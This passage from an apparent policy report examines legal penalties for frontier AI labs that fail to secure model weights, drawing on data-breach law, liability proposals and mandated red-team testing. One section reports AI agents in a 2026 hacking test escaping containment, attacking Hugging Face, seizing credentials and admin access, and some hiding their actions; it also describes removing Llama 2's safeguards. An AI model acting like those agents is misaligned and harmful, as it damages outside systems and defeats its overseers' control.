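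The government did not allege that a breach had occurred at Illumina. It contended that the company's claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred", a phrase that Orrick's *Medical Devices, Cybersecurity & The False Claims Act* (2025) attributes to the settlement's recitals. Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight DOJ’s Enforcement Priorities* notes that the government did not allege a breach in other recent cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act either. The Act is therefore a working example of a lapse-based penalty, although Illumina's settlement is a weak precedent because it included no finding of liability and no court ruled on the government's theory. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* adds that the absence of a breach should still affect whether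 the government can prove damages, and how large they are.

The Act gives insiders a much stronger reason to come forward than the state AI laws do. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who brought the case, received $1.9 million, about 19 percent of the settlement. But even with that incentive, a whistleblower suit may not bring a quick result. The alleged conduct lasted more than seven years, and the settlement came about two years after Lenore sued in 2023, whereas Calder lost its weights in a few months.

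The Act would apply to an AI lab only through its sales to the government. The allegations against Illumina concerned the security of the product that agencies bought, and Calder could argue that a stray copy of its weights did not make its service any less secure for a federal customer. The government would have a better case if the contract required Calder to keep its weights on restricted systems. Agencies could write such clauses without a new AI law. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with audit requirements in government purchasing that would be strictest for uses such as health and defense.

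### Does compulsory security prevent breaches?

Enforcing these rules does little good if the measures they require don't work. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from hospitals, because US law makes them disclose breaches and researchers have detailed data on the security products they buy.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security measures that organizations adopted before any breach with measures they adopted in response to one. The study used data on 2,386 healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. Its statistical model estimated how each factor changed the rate of breaches over time.

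In a version of the analysis that valued security controls by their estimated cost, each additional unit of proactive investment was associated with a breach rate about 4 percent lower. Reactive investment made no measurable difference. When a law put pressure on the organization, the reduction from proactive investment shrank to about 1 percent per unit. Kwon and Johnson concluded that organizations gain more from security they choose than from security forced on them. One possible reason is that an organization under a mandate concentrates on meeting it and thinks less about the threats it faces.

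The same analysis also linked legal pressure to fewer breaches, which complicates using this result against security mandates. For an organization with no security investment, the estimated breach rate was about 79 percent lower with the law than without it, and this advantage shrank as investment rose. The law therefore seems to have most helped the organizations that invested least, while reducing the benefit of extra spending. The estimate of that reduction is fairly uncertain, at less than two standard errors from zero. This gives regulators a reason to set a minimum and let labs choose how to go beyond it.

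The study shows associations and cannot prove that either the law or the spending prevented breaches. Well-run hospitals may both invest early and suffer fewer breaches for other reasons, although Kwon and Johnson included a correction for organizations choosing their own kind of investment. Hospitals also cannot report breaches they never notice, which would be a much bigger problem in a study of state espionage against AI labs.

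*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that had attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. The hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not improve further the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders.

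That last result is discouraging for AI labs, because a bribed or planted employee is one of the most likely ways to lose model weights. But the federal program mainly aimed to spread electronic records, so its result does not show that rules can never reduce insider theft. A rule that limited who could copy a file would address insiders much more directly.

Other research supports the worry about box-ticking. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) found that some hospitals adopt security technology more for show than for use, which affects how much they benefit from it. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years, found that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches without greater awareness of threats and countermeasures. An inspector who checks only whether Calder has bought access-control software would miss the researchers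 who worked around it because it was slow. Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, instead of confirming the measures a company prefers to show them. Regulators can also require simulated attacks to test whether the defenses work.

### When a lab rewrites its own plan

Anthropic narrowed its security commitments in May 2025, as critics reported at the time. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, then included a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard. According to Anthropic's update log, version 2.2 of the policy, dated May 14, amended a footnote to exclude both "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to address. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

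Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Critics objected that the company had weakened the requirements just before it had to meet them. They also doubted that the change was small, given the dispute over how many people count as sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Its update log gives no reason for it and refers readers to a changelog attached to the policy. The policy's general reason for leaving some attackers outside ASL-3 was that further testing should confirm that the model would not much increase their ability to do harm. This makes some sense for a state with large resources, but it is less convincing for a lone insider, because they could sell the weights to a criminal group that the standard was supposed to stop.

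No law at the time would have fined Anthropic for breaking its framework, so fear of a penalty does not explain the change. A law like California's would give a lab another reason to narrow its promises. California allows 30 days to publish a change, so Calder could weaken its plan the week its researchers made the second copy and tell the public a month later.

Labs also change these documents often. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The 2025 policy had a numbered section on the ASL-3 Security Standard, while the July 2026 version covers the ASLs in an appendix of notes and gives more space to risk reports and external review. An enforcer would have to establish which version applied on the day of the alleged lapse and whether it still contained the promise.

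Labs do need to revise their plans to keep up with attackers, and a company that could never withdraw a commitment would make very few. Anthropic also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its policy gave it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards, though it admits that other hopes for the policy did not come true. This is a self-assessment, and its main example is about preventing customers from misusing a model to make chemical or biological weapons rather than preventing theft.

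A law can keep much of this flexibility without letting the lab decide everything. It could let a lab strengthen its plan immediately but require the lab to notify the regulator before a weaker version takes effect. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would limit how much a lab could weaken its plan, provided the fines clearly applied to violations of those requirements. The EU's code already requires signatories to count insiders among the attackers they intend to stop, so a signatory whose own security standard no longer covered threats from a large group of employees could still have to explain to the AI Office how it protects its weights from them.

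## Penalties after a compromise

Most data-security law combines the two approaches. A breach usually starts the investigation, and the regulator examines whether the company's safeguards were good enough before deciding on a penalty. Regulators in Europe and the United States have applied this fault standard to thefts of personal data for years, but nobody has yet applied it to a theft of model weights.

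### How Europe fines companies after a breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data since May 2018. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, given current technology, the cost and the likely harm to people. It gives encryption and regular testing as examples but does not list compulsory measures. A company that discovers a breach must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours, so many large cases begin with the company's own report.

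Under Article 83 of the GDPR, weak security can cost a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. Regulators often also cite the GDPR's general principle that organizations must keep data secure, which doubles both limits. When setting a fine, they must consider how many people the failure affected, how much damage it did, whether the company was negligent, and whether it reported the problem itself. In December 2023, in a case involving the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine only intentional or negligent violations, so a breach can increase a fine but cannot justify one by itself.

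The same court addressed this point more directly nine days later, in case C-340/21. In 2019, hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people online. One of those people sued for about €510 because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. The court held that a successful attack does not prove the agency's security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organizations to manage risk, not eliminate it, and that judges must examine the actual security measures.

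But the burden of proof was on the agency, which had to show that its measures were appropriate. It could not escape liability just by pointing out that criminals had done the damage, but had to show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused it. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet.

A law on model weights could borrow the rule on proof and make the lab show that it took proper care. If thieves took the weights of Calder AI, the invented lab, Calder would have the access logs, the storage records and the staff who know what went wrong, and an outsider would have almost none of this. The rule would also help with the problem in the earlier example, where Calder stopped buying its security upgrade once regulators could prove fault in only nine cases out of ten. However, the Bulgarian ruling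 concerned a claim for compensation, and a regulator seeking a GDPR fine still has to establish negligence. The rule on fear is harder to borrow, since a stolen model has no list of named people whose data is in it.

### From £183 million to £20 million

In June 2018, an attacker got into British Airways' network using the login of a supplier's employee, and later began diverting card details that customers typed into the airline's website. The attacker may have had access to data on about 430,000 customers and staff. British Airways did not notice until an outsider alerted it on September 5, and it told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) the next day. The GDPR still applied in the UK then.

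The ICO found that the airline could have limited staff access more tightly, required more than a password for remote logins, and run simulated attacks, all without excessive cost. Setting the amount of the fine was more difficult than establishing fault.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Proposed fine, July 2019 | £183.39 million |
| New starting point, after the ICO dropped an internal formula based on turnover | £30 million |
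| After a 20 percent reduction for prompt reporting, cooperation, repairs and similar factors | £24 million |
| After a further reduction for the effects of the pandemic, October 2020 | £20 million |

The pandemic explains only £4 million of the drop. Most of the drop happened when the airline challenged the formula and the ICO abandoned it. The final fine was about 0.16 percent of the airline's 2017 turnover and 4 percent of the maximum the GDPR allowed.

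Such a discount could remove Calder's incentive to buy its upgrade. A $1.5 billion penalty under a fault standard was just enough to make Calder buy it. A penalty of 4 percent of that amount would add only about $3 million a year to the cost of going without the upgrade, far below the $70 million needed. British Airways is only one case, and some later GDPR fines have been much larger, but a lab's lawyers would certainly know about the case.

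### The FTC and "reasonable" security

The US has no general law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which contains no security rules. A company deceives its customers if it promises good security and does not provide it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

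The FTC has built a standard of reasonable security from these general words, mostly through settlements. When it announced its fiftieth data-security settlement in 2014, it said that it does not require perfect security and that a breach alone does not mean a company broke the law. It has also acted without any known breach, as in its 2002 settlement with Microsoft over the company's promises about the security of its Passport login service.

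Two court cases set the limits of this approach. Hackers broke into the systems of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009, stole details of more than 619,000 payment cards and, according to the FTC, caused more than $10.6 million in fraud losses. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what the standard was. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed a file of patient data. The order required LabMD to make its whole security program reasonable, which the judges found too vague to enforce.

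The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban. It can negotiate payments and impose an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates the order. In 2019, the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million after a breach exposed data on about 147 million people. Much of that went to a compensation fund, and the civil penalties went to the states and another federal agency.

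The FTC could take action against an AI lab over stolen model weights if the lab had publicly promised to protect them. Without a promise, the FTC would have to show a likely injury to consumers. That is easy when card numbers are stolen, but with a stolen model the FTC would have to persuade a court that the thieves were likely to use it against people who may never have heard of the lab.

### The proposal to make labs pay regardless of fault

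Under a fault standard, a lab that was careful owes nothing to a hospital that criminals attack with its stolen model. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) proposed removing the fault requirement for catastrophic damage. A developer that released a frontier model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for such damage done with them, regardless of who did it. The proposal follows the rule for nuclear power, where owners are responsible for the damage their plants cause, whoever was at fault.

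The proposal came out of an experiment with Meta's Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. Seventeen participants pretended to be bioterrorists and openly asked for help obtaining a historical pandemic virus. The standard model refused almost every request, while a version whose safeguards other people had removed nearly always tried to answer. No participant came away with a complete plan in the one to three hours they had, although one came very close. The experiment had no comparison group using only the web, so it cannot show how much the model helped beyond what a web search would have. Training the original model had cost millions, but removing its safeguards had cost only about $200, so a thief who stole a model could easily afford to do this.

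The liability would have limits:

- It would apply only above a threshold of deaths or economic damage, which Gopal and colleagues suggest setting as a fraction of Covid-19's toll.
- The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known.
- Legislators could cap the total, as US law does for nuclear accidents.
- Developers would have to carry insurance for it, with severe criminal penalties for those who did not.

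This plan relies heavily on insurance. Premiums would rise with the danger of a model's abilities, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure. Developers would hire good evaluators to reduce the insurer's uncertainty and lower their premiums. The government would not have to list required security controls, and taxpayers would no longer bear the risk without compensation.

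Calder would owe nothing under this proposal for the harm its stolen model did in the hospital attack, because that harm would fall far below any fraction of Covid-19 that a legislature would plausibly choose as the threshold. After a catastrophe, a lab would owe the same whether it had published its weights on purpose or lost them to the most capable intelligence service in the world. A lab that protects its weights still benefits because theft is less likely, but many people will find the equal treatment unfair.

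The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. Investigators can usually trace a nuclear accident to a particular reactor. Nuclear plants also need a license and undergo constant inspection, so strict liability supplements direct regulation rather than replacing it. Insurers of AI labs would have to price an event that has never happened, and if none would offer a policy, compulsory insurance would work as a ban on the model. Supporters could reply that a model nobody will insure should perhaps not exist. That position is coherent, but it is a much bigger policy than a liability rule.

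### Ball's case against tort law, and how far it reaches

Tort law lets people sue over wrongful injuries. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that it is a poor way to govern frontier model development, for several reasons that would apply to both negligence and strict liability claims.

The main argument against making developers liable for misuse is that AI will be infrastructure that everything else runs on, like electricity or the phone network. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made calls on its lines. Liability usually depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and since intelligence contributes to nearly everything people do, almost any misuse of it is foreseeable in some sense. Holding developers liable for all of it would come close to making them pay for all of society's wrongs.

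Ball's other objections are practical. Randomly chosen juries with no expertise would write the first real standards, in whatever order accidents came to court. Plaintiffs would sue whichever company had the most money. Roughly half of the money in US tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and others unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. Ball also worries that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

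Ball instead proposes that private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers and audit them every year. A certified developer would have a safe harbor from tort claims over misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which later praised the FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers.

Most of the platform argument concerns paying customers, not thieves. Ball accepts that an electricity company should pay when badly maintained lines start a fire, and that Google should pay if a carelessly run data center explodes and damages a neighbor's house. A theft of weights made possible by poor security looks more like the fire than like the fraudulent phone call. Labs can also foresee attempts to steal valuable weights much more easily than everything customers might do with a model.

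The practical objections are stronger, since a jury would have no more settled practice to rely on than a judge would. The history of the 1980s is also a reason to doubt the plan from Gopal and colleagues, which depends on insurers being willing to sell policies. Even so, the replies to Ball suggest particular designs. An expert regulator could decide fault instead of a jury, and a fixed penalty for the theft would avoid disputes over how much harm each plaintiff suffered.

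A legislature that adopted Ball's safe harbor would need to word it carefully. The paper mostly describes protection against claims over misuse by customers or users, but its outline of the proposal refers to "misuse by others", which could include someone who steals the model's weights. A certified lab that was merely careless in protecting them might then owe nothing to the thief's victims.

### When the theft, its cause or the attacker is unclear

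A lab can be penalized for a compromise only if someone notices it. An intruder took data on all three billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, but the company did not disclose the breach until December 2016 and took almost another year to work out that every account was affected. Stolen personal data tends to resurface because criminals sell it or use it for fraud, while a state would probably keep stolen model weights to itself.

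The cause of a harm can be just as hard to establish. Identity theft victims can rarely tell which of several breaches exposed their details, and tracing the hospital attack to Calder's stolen copy would be no easier. Regulators in data cases mostly avoid this problem by penalizing the company for inadequate security at the time of the breach. The ICO, for example, could fine British Airways without linking its breach to any particular fraud. A law on weights could do the same by penalizing the lab for the theft itself.

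There are attackers whom no company could have stopped, but a foreign state's involvement does not show that an attack was unstoppable. In February 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the break-in at Equifax, which had nonetheless paid over the breach. According to the FTC, the intruders got in through a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix after receiving a warning in March 2017. A regulator therefore has to ask how the intruders got in, which is possible under a fault standard but not under strict liability.

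### Getting companies to admit a theft

A company that knows about a breach may decide to hide it. In 2016, hackers took data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and told nobody for a year. The FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the US states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to probation.

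The most common legal response to a data breach is to require the company to notify the people affected. California's notification law took effect in 2003, and most other states soon copied it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the effect of these laws from differences in when states adopted them, using consumer complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an estimated 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version, with data only to 2007, put the reduction at just under 2 percent.

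The estimate may understate the benefit, because the laws may also have led more victims to realize what had happened and complain. More important for AI, the average combines two effects. Customers who receive a letter can cancel a card or watch their accounts, and companies that want to avoid sending one may improve their security. Only the second effect has a clear counterpart for model weights, because nobody can cancel a stolen model. But a quick report could let the government and other labs look for the same intruder, a benefit that a study of identity theft would not capture.

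Reports to a regulator also give it evidence against the company, which is the discouragement to looking for thefts that came up earlier. A lower penalty for companies that come forward can offset this. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction must be. A company will report if the reduced penalty is slightly less than what it would expect to pay, on average, by keeping quiet. Suppose Calder knows about a theft for which it would owe $1.5 billion:

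| Chance that the theft comes to light anyway | Average cost of silence | Smallest reduction that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.2 billion | 20% |
| 50% | $750 million | 50% |
| 20% | $300 million | 80% |
| 5% | $75 million | 95% |

British Airways received a 20 percent reduction for prompt reporting and several other factors combined. By this arithmetic, a reduction of that size would persuade a company to report only if it thought discovery at least 80 percent likely. A theft by a state has perhaps a one-in-20 chance of discovery, so the lab would need to escape nearly the whole penalty. A legislature can instead add a separate penalty for concealment, but it has to be large. The Dutch regulator fined the travel site Booking.com only €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

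The best evidence on how such credit works comes from environmental law. Since the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or cut the punitive part of its penalties for companies that find, report and promptly fix their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. The agency also inspected these companies less afterward, which their improvement suggests was justified. Companies that report themselves may differ from others in ways the data do not show.

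Two other studies make the result less encouraging for weight theft. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement action, and if reporting brought immunity from prosecution. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that most violations companies reported to the EPA were minor, often paperwork failures. Credit for reporting therefore seems to work best alongside inspections, and companies may still not report their worst problems.

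### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR counted about 700 agents, a figure OpenAI called accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. The agents got into customers' accounts at two other services as well.

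OpenAI was also a victim. Its agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Some tried to hide their actions, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). This was plainly a compromise of a frontier lab, but an unusual one, because the intruders were the lab's own models and a test the lab was running led to the intrusion.

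OpenAI had warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that even after the attack, OpenAI did not realize its own test was behind the Hugging Face breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. A lab that can fail to recognize an attack that began on its own computers could easily miss a theft by a careful attacker.

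### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

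Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI, not on SB 53, although that act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk resembles part of the first claim.

As in other data-security cases, the break-in drew the state's attention, but the complaint argues that OpenAI was at fault for what it did beforehand. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also points to the missed warnings and to OpenAI's own statements over nearly a decade about the risk of AI-powered attacks.

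OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have both acknowledged that their models hacked real systems during testing. These acknowledgments may help OpenAI argue that it met its industry's normal standard, but a court does not have to accept that standard as sufficient if the whole industry was careless. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

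California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 for each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A court could count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and the state's false advertising law. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

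Court orders may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. An order to isolate tests, or to stop them when an alarm goes off, would slow its research. The LabMD ruling suggests that the state should ask for specific measures rather than just reasonable safety. That ruling does not bind a California court, but vague orders are difficult for any judge to enforce.

The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, as did the technical report that supplies much of the public evidence. Judges setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law consider factors such as the seriousness, number and willfulness of the violations and the company's assets. Voluntary reporting is not on the statute's list, although a judge can consider other circumstances. Other labs will notice whether OpenAI's openness earns it any reduction. The state, however, complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions,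 leaving the full extent of the problem unknown.

Others are pursuing OpenAI over the same events. A public interest law nonprofit has sued in California state court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general has sent a subpoena. Ball's 2025 paper is otherwise skeptical of lawsuits, but it makes an exception for a case much like this one. If an OpenAI model escaped from testing and began defrauding people, Ball wrote, the company "could and likely should face tort liability".

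### What the FTC has demanded

On September 30, an FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It was the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The agency was already concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent.

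Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of about 50 pages each, demanding documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies have received similar demands, but the FTC has not named them. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026).

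The FTC usually examines both what a company promised and what it did. Its subpoenas seek marketing materials as evidence of the promises, and incident and safeguard records as evidence of the conduct. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has used the same authority against companies that did not take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data.

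FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" with desires of their own, and has suggested that the developers who instruct them are liable for the harm. He also thinks the agency's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, and Infobae, citing Ars Technica, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of these notices.

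Ferguson's view contrasts with OpenAI's statement that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". If he is right, OpenAI in effect carried out the break-in, and whether its safeguards were reasonable matters less. On OpenAI's account, the case is closer to an ordinary failure to contain something dangerous, and the main question is whether its precautions were adequate.

Ferguson's earlier position may make an unfairness case harder to bring. Two years ago, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. As Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that an unfairness claim requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. The known damage in July fell mainly on other companies' systems, so the FTC might struggle to show much injury to consumers. A deception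 case would be easier, because the FTC could compare what the labs told the public about their testing with the subpoenaed records.

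## Testing security with simulated attacks

A regulator can test a lab's defenses before any theft by having an authorized team try to break in, then requiring the lab to repair any weaknesses the team finds. The test shows how the defenses perform against people trying to beat them, but the model weights never leave the lab. Regulators already test nuclear plants and large financial firms this way, and none of the main schemes fines a company simply because the attackers succeeded.

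### What a simulated attack can show

An audit based on a company's own records could easily miss a second copy of the weights like Calder AI's. A team told to reach the weights by any lawful route could look beyond those records. If it got in, it would also learn whether an alarm sounds and whether anyone responds, which policy documents can't show.

A simulated attack provides much stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the rules for tests of financial firms, allows a team of as few as three outside testers and requires the attack to last at least 12 weeks, so a test can involve as little as 36 person-weeks of work. A state operation at RAND's SL4 has 100 people and a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Testers also have to obey the law, so they cannot bribe or threaten an engineer.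 If three people working lawfully can reach Calder's weights, a foreign intelligence service almost certainly can too, but it might also succeed where they fail.

A lab can also pass by luck. A lab that loses to a given team half the time would still win three tests in a row one time in eight, and at one test every three years, those three tests would take most of a decade. Test results, like audit conclusions, also go out of date quickly, and the Hacktron case showed that attackers' tools can improve overnight.

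Regulators have ways to learn more from a short test. The EU rules let a firm help stuck testers, for example by giving them access to an internal network, so that they can test the inner defenses. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, testers also give their opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. Neither method reproduces an attack by a state, but both can reveal weak inner defenses behind strong outer ones.

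### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

Since 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run "force-on-force" inspections, in which a mock enemy attacks a nuclear plant. Every plant must be able to defend itself against an attacker whose characteristics, equipment and tactics are set out in an official description called the design basis threat. Federal law has required a test at least every three years since 2005.

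The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how the tests worked in 2025. Inspectors walked the site, studied the guards' plan and ran drills on a model of the plant. With help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. The mock attackers tried to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that a real attack would have damaged the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards fought them with simulated weapons while another kept protecting the plant.

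The defenders did well in 30 of the 33 exercises that year. The NRC rated two "ineffective", meaning a failure, and one "marginal" because the attackers reached only some of the equipment they needed. In earlier tests, mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, has pressed the NRC for stricter security for decades.

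Plants have faced very minor consequences for losing. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to a "green" finding, the least serious of four grades, and the NRC takes no further action on a green finding once the plant has corrected the problem. The agency can fine a plant or shut it down, but it reserves its stronger responses for more serious findings.

In 2026 the NRC decided to stop treating a plant's loss in a simulated attack as a violation. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper from February, argued that simulations and pauses can distort the result, and that the "effective" and "ineffective" labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over planning. Plants would still have to correct their weaknesses. The staff conceded that the change could look like reduced accountability. The change will also end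 the yearly public count of ineffective exercises.

The commissioners agreed in April and went further. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will stop running the exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and will instead observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom said that the agency will still choose the target, and that plants' knowledge of their own buildings will make the scenarios more realistic.

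Lyman calls the decision legally dubious, and the 2005 law does say that the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations and must mitigate conflicts of interest. The industry proposed much the same arrangement after its poor results in the 1990s, and the leader of the NRC's test team dismissed it as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Dropping the label probably matters less than letting companies run the exercise, because a green finding carried no fine, while a company that runs its own test has many opportunities to make it easier.

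### Secret attacks on banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, unless a regulator sets a different interval. The requirement applies mainly to the largest banks, payment companies, exchanges and insurers. The tests take place on the live systems that run the firm's critical services.

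A test begins when the authority notifies the firm. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the security staff, who would otherwise be more alert than usual. The firm hires an outside company to study who might attack it, and the control team picks at least three scenarios from that work. The testers then try to reach agreed targets, called flags. The testers can be the firm's own employees if the authority approves, but the firm must use outsiders for at least every third test, and the most significant banks must always use them.

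The test has no pass mark. At the end the authority issues an attestation that the firm ran the test properly, whether or not the testers reached their flags. The firm must also submit a repair plan with the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix, an expected completion date and the people responsible. The EU rules set a deadline for the plan but none for the repairs. A firm that used all the time available would submit its plan more than four months after the attack ended, which is longer than the three months thieves took to find Calder's second copy.

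Britain's older scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets no fixed interval between tests. Regulators choose firms as part of their normal supervision and can request a test after an incident to check the repairs. A firm can also ask for a test. The firm being tested hires accredited private companies to study the threats and carry out the attack, which usually takes about 14 weeks including planning and review. The Bank's guide says CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". The firm and regulators agree on a repair plan, which regulators then track for six to 12 months or longer.

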